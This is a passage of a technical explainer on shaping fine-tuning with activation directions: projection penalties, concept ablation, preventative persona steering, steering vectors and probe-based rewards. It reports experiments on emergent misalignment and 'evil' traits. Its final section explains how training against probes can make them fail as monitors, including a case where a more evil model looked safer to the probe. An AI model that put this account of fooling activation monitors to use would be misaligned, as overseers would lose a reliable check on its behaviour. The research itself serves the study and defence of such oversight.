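To compare them, suppose an activation h = (x, y) starts at (0, 0) and v = (1, 0), but later layers use both coordinates, so the strength of the trait in the model's answer is x + y. Its strength in the training data is 2, so the task loss is (x + y − 2)². Without intervention, gradient descent moves both coordinates equally and ends at (1, 1).

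### A penalty on the projection

With a penalty of λ = 1, the loss becomes (x + y − 2)² + x². The table shows gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Projection x | Other coordinate y | Trait in the answer | Trait without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 1.99 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

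The penalty slows the learning of the trait but doesn't prevent it. After 50 steps the projection has almost vanished, while the answer expresses the trait as strongly as the data do. The lowest possible loss is at (0, 2) for any positive λ, so a stronger penalty doesn't change where training ends. This outcome requires a second direction that later layers treat like v. The search that found more than 800 code-writing vectors showed that such directions can exist in real models.

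A plain squared penalty has another drawback, which is that it pulls the projection towards zero even if the original model had a useful nonzero value there. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, avoid this by penalising only changes from the original model in the unwanted direction. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

ReLU(z_θ − z₀)²,

where z_θ and z₀ are its activity in the trained and original models on the same text. If z₀ is 3, an activity of 5 costs 4 and an activity of 2 costs nothing. For latents that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

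They applied this penalty to 20 SAE latents at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. To choose the latents, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then looked for latents whose average activity had changed. They kept those that caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the misaligned one. Penalising random latents instead did not protect the model against misalignment.

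The test was demanding because the model was supposed to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts. With λ = 1,000 the rate fell to 21%. With λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. With the layers after layer 20 frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

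Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on other kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. Averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. At similar levels of task performance, the penalty reduced misalignment more than either preventative steering or a KL penalty on the model's outputs. These results are for one pass through the training data.

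### Removing the component in the forward pass

If v has unit length, h − (v·h)v is the part of h orthogonal to v. For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the projection is 2 and the remaining activation is (0.8, −0.6). The Jacobian of this operation is I − vvᵀ, so a gradient g from later layers becomes g − (v·g)v. For example, the gradient (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), which is also orthogonal to v. Later layers can't use the removed component, and no gradient along v passes back to earlier layers through this operation. But a later sublayer can write v into the residual stream again, so a program may have to repeat the removal at several layers.

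Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They find directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, remove them throughout fine-tuning, and then test the model without removing them. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the method reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

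*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested removal on Qwen2.5 14B, using directions taken entirely from the original model. The model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in its activations reflected only the description. Nadaf combined the main directions of these differences into a small subspace and removed it at three layers during fine-tuning.

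Removing the subspace reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero across all 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%, although Nadaf did not match the two subspaces for how much of the activation they carried. The first subspace overlapped with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character. Nadaf repeated the experiment without the overlap, to test whether removal worked by disrupting that character, and misalignment still fell to zero.

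The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, and its adherence to the narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf measured adherence on the same alignment scale as misalignment, so any intervention that generally improves answers will lower it. The experiment can't show that removal separates learning the narrow task from its broad side effects. In the two-coordinate example, removal leaves y as the only way to fit the data, and training ends with y = 2. Without such an alternative, the model can't learn the task.

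Removal probably works more by altering the forward pass than by blocking the gradient along v, because blocking the gradient alone had almost no effect in two experiments. Nadaf left the forward pass unchanged and removed the subspace from the weight gradient of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. The comparison with removal is inexact because the removal experiment trained a different set of weights. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) deleted the gradient's component along a direction for "evil" at every layer and token while training Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers. The model scored 89.6 out of 100 for evil, compared with 90.0 without the change. A weight update with no component along v can still raise the projection later, since it changes the inputs to every layer above.

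### Adding the trait so that the weights need not learn it

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and leaves it out afterwards. If the added vector already makes the model express the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the training data.

In the two-coordinate example, adding 2v gives an answer of x + 2 + y, which matches the data from the start. The gradient is therefore zero and both coordinates stay at zero, so taking the vector away after training leaves an answer without the trait. Adding only v leaves half of the trait to learn, and training ends at (0.5, 0.5). Adding 3v overshoots, so training moves the activation to (−0.5, −0.5), and the answer without the vector expresses the opposite of the trait. Unlike the penalty and removal, steering removes the pressure to learn the trait through either coordinate.

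Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it answers under instructions to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it answers under instructions to avoid it. Projections onto this vector can also be used to screen training data for examples likely to teach the trait. A later post, *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method to teaching a model new facts.

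Grant and colleagues independently tested preventative steering by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on moderately or intensely evil answers while adding the persona vector at layer 20 with a strength of 2. On the moderate data, the evil score after training was 1.3 with the vector and 34.3 without it. On the intense data, it was 33.3 with the vector and 91.7 without it. With a random vector of the same length, 98% of the trait remained, so the protection depended on the vector's direction. Steering also reduced a trait that a model already had. When a model trained on the intense data was trained further on the same data, adding the vector lowered its final score by 61 points compared with further training without it.

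The gradient measurements fit the simple example. At the start of ordinary training on the intense data, the direction of descent at layer 20 had an average cosine of 0.012 with the persona vector, so training pushed activations towards the trait. With the vector added, the cosine was −0.021, and training pushed back. Small cosines like these are normal in a space with thousands of dimensions. Grant and colleagues then forced the sign of this component during one epoch of training without a steering vector:

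| Gradient along the persona vector | Evil score, evil data | Evil score, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Always reduces the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Always increases the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

The sign clearly affects what the model learns, but these interventions were extreme. Forcing the gradient to increase the trait lowered the coherence score from 89 to 31. The sign also only partly explains preventative steering. Deleting the gradient's component along v while the vector was present raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, so fine-tuning still increased the score by only about half as much as usual.

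The loss reveals another gap between the example and a real model. The chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ_t v·∇L_t,

where ∇L_t is the gradient with respect to the activation at token t. The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the summed gradient along v changes sign. In the example, training at that strength teaches the model nothing. For the evil data, the lowest loss was at a strength of 0.75, but the final score was still 63 at a strength of 1 and fell to 2.8 only at a strength of 9. A fixed vector can't reproduce how the trait varies from token to token, which may be why so much is left to learn at the lowest loss.

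Strong steering also interferes with learning harmless behaviour. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, the model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and higher strengths prevented it entirely. Protection also varies by trait and model. For example, a hallucination vector lowered the hallucination score of Qwen2.5 7B only from 99.3 to 86.0.

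Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether the method also changes how often models comply with harmful requests. Arditi and Chen had recommended it because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy and coherence stayed nearly constant in the new tests as well, but training with a hallucination vector greatly changed the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

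| Model | Attacks succeed, no vector | Attacks succeed, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector affected compliance much more than it affected hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models much more compliant, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage rather than improved the models. Sycophancy vectors had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often (11.9% instead of 8.2%), while compliance on another set of unsafe prompts fell. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

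The sign of the added vector matters because subtracting the trait during training gives the weights more of it to learn. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes, steering away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

### Steering vectors that help a model learn a task

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) use the same mechanism to improve what a model learns. A reference solution to a maths problem differs from the model's own attempt in style and format as well as in correctness. For each training problem, they subtract the average activation on the model's attempt from the average activation on the reference solution. During training, they rotate the activations at a middle layer a tenth of the way towards this difference, without changing their length. They do not change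 the activations at test time.

The table gives average accuracy over three runs. The reference solutions in the fourth row come from a larger model that writes out long reasoning.

| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, school maths | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school maths | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition maths | 42.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, competition maths, long reasoning | 18.1% | 33.5% |
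| Qwen2.5 1.5B, programming | 46.1% | 46.5% |

Random vectors lowered accuracy on school maths by about four points, so the gain depends on the direction. Adding the vector at test time didn't help a model trained without it and lowered the accuracy of one trained with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector supplies the style of the reference solution during training, leaving the weights to learn what makes the solution correct. In support, training with the vector changed the activations in a direction almost orthogonal to it (cosine −0.05), whereas ordinary fine-tuning moved them partly along it. This result would be expected if preventative steering works by making some of the learning unnecessary.

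The best layer differed between model families. The per-problem vectors raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B by only 0.2 points at the default layer, but they gave clear gains on school maths at other middle layers.

### Scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a reward and becomes more likely to write answers with high rewards. If π_θ(y) is the probability of an answer y, R(y) its reward and b the average reward, the update follows

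E[(R(y) − b)·∇log π_θ(y)].

When a probe's score is used as the reward, it enters training only as a number. No gradient passes through the probe, so the optimiser has no information about how to change an activation to raise the score. If the average score is 0.6, an answer that scores 0.9 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.3 becomes less likely.

Chen and colleagues use a projection to correct a weakness in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each problem, here eight, and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Before training, the researchers compute a difference-of-means direction from correct and wrong answers. They then adjust each wrong answer's advantage, the number GRPO uses in place of R(y) − b, by adding 0.1 times the answer's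 standardised projection onto this direction.

If all eight answers are wrong, an answer whose projection is one standard deviation above average gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of zero. If one of the eight is correct, the same projection raises a wrong answer's advantage only from about −0.4 to −0.3. The projection therefore has the most influence when no answer is correct, and it then rewards wrong answers for resembling correct ones internally. This is useful if the resemblance reflects partly correct reasoning, but one can't tell this from the projection alone.

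Accuracy rose in all six comparisons on mathematics, by 0.3 to 2.7 points, and the models also did better on maths tests they had not trained on. One model improved on programming, one stayed the same and one got worse. Gains of this size could partly be noise.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) base the reward mainly on a probe's score. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and aims to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is slow and expensive, so Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to label examples, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels.

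The system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. The program shows Gemma each suspect claim in a new context and asks it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and a probe on that copy's activations estimates whether the retraction or correction is good. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.
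4. Reinforcement learning updates the model that wrote the response.

After 360 training steps, the whole system reduced false claims by 58%, through three effects. The trained model made fewer false claims even without the monitoring system, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 points came from the corrections themselves, with the program choosing the best of 32 attempts. The original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already reduced false claims by about 31%, so training accounts for only part of the 58%.

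The trained model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so its 10-point improvement didn't come from saying less. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on other standard tests changed by about a point or less. Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, against an estimated $344,000 with the search-based Gemini grader. Using the probes to select among candidate corrections also worked better than having Gemma grade them in words, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates.

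### Whether training on a measure destroys it

Researchers also use probes and concept directions to monitor models, because activations may reveal something the text doesn't show. Critics object that training against such a measure teaches the model to satisfy it, so the measure no longer works as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues describe this as a common claim and argue that their design avoids the problem. The objection rests on several premises, and the evidence for them differs.

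A measure can diverge from the concept it stands for. In the two-coordinate example, the projection ends near zero while the answer fully expresses the trait. A researcher who looked only at the loss and the projection would conclude that the training had fully succeeded.

The objection also depends on training finding the divergence. A penalty's gradient passes through the score, so the optimiser can lower the score by changing how the model represents the trait without changing the text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment gradually returned over more epochs of training, even under strong penalties, probably through directions that the penalty didn't cover.

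Defenders reply that this depends on the mechanism, because a frozen copy receives only the text that the trained model writes. In the example, moving the trait from x to y wouldn't change the text, so it couldn't change the reward. The trained model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy scores wrongly. Prasad and colleagues added the scores for legibility and relevance partly to keep the text natural. They conclude that, in their experiment, learning to correct false claims was easier than evading the probe, but accept that more training might change this.

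Gemini, which could search the web, graded fewer claims as false, which supports Prasad and colleagues' conclusion. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so the probes and the final test may share errors. The team checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk. Factual claims are also unusually easy to verify. For a trait such as deception, researchers may have no outside source to check whether a lower score reflects a real change in the model, and they need a monitor most in such cases.

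Preventative steering does not directly train the model to lower a score, but it can still make the original measure misleading. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on the intense data while adding the evil vector, its answers became more evil, yet its activations had a lower projection onto the vector than the original model's. A monitor with a threshold on that projection would have rated the new model as safer. The projection fell because training counteracted the added vector, and the trait that remained must have depended on something else.

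The last premise is that losing one measure means losing the ability to monitor. Defenders answer that researchers can train on some measures and keep others for checking. Prasad and colleagues did part of this by using one set of probes to detect false claims and another to supply rewards. After 360 steps of training, the reward probes chose corrections as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, so training had not noticeably damaged them.

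A separate measure is useful only if it doesn't fail whenever the first probe does. In the two-coordinate example, a second probe that reads x would also miss the trait, but a test of the answer itself would find it. Two probes trained on the same labels and the same layer may have a similar weakness. A held-out measure also stops being independent if researchers repeatedly choose the penalty strength or stopping point that gives it the best value, because they are then optimising it too. A stricter check is to collect new examples from the trained model, have people or an outside grader label them by what the answers do, and fit a new probe to their activations. If the new probe finds the trait where the old one doesn't, training has changed the representation more than the behaviour.
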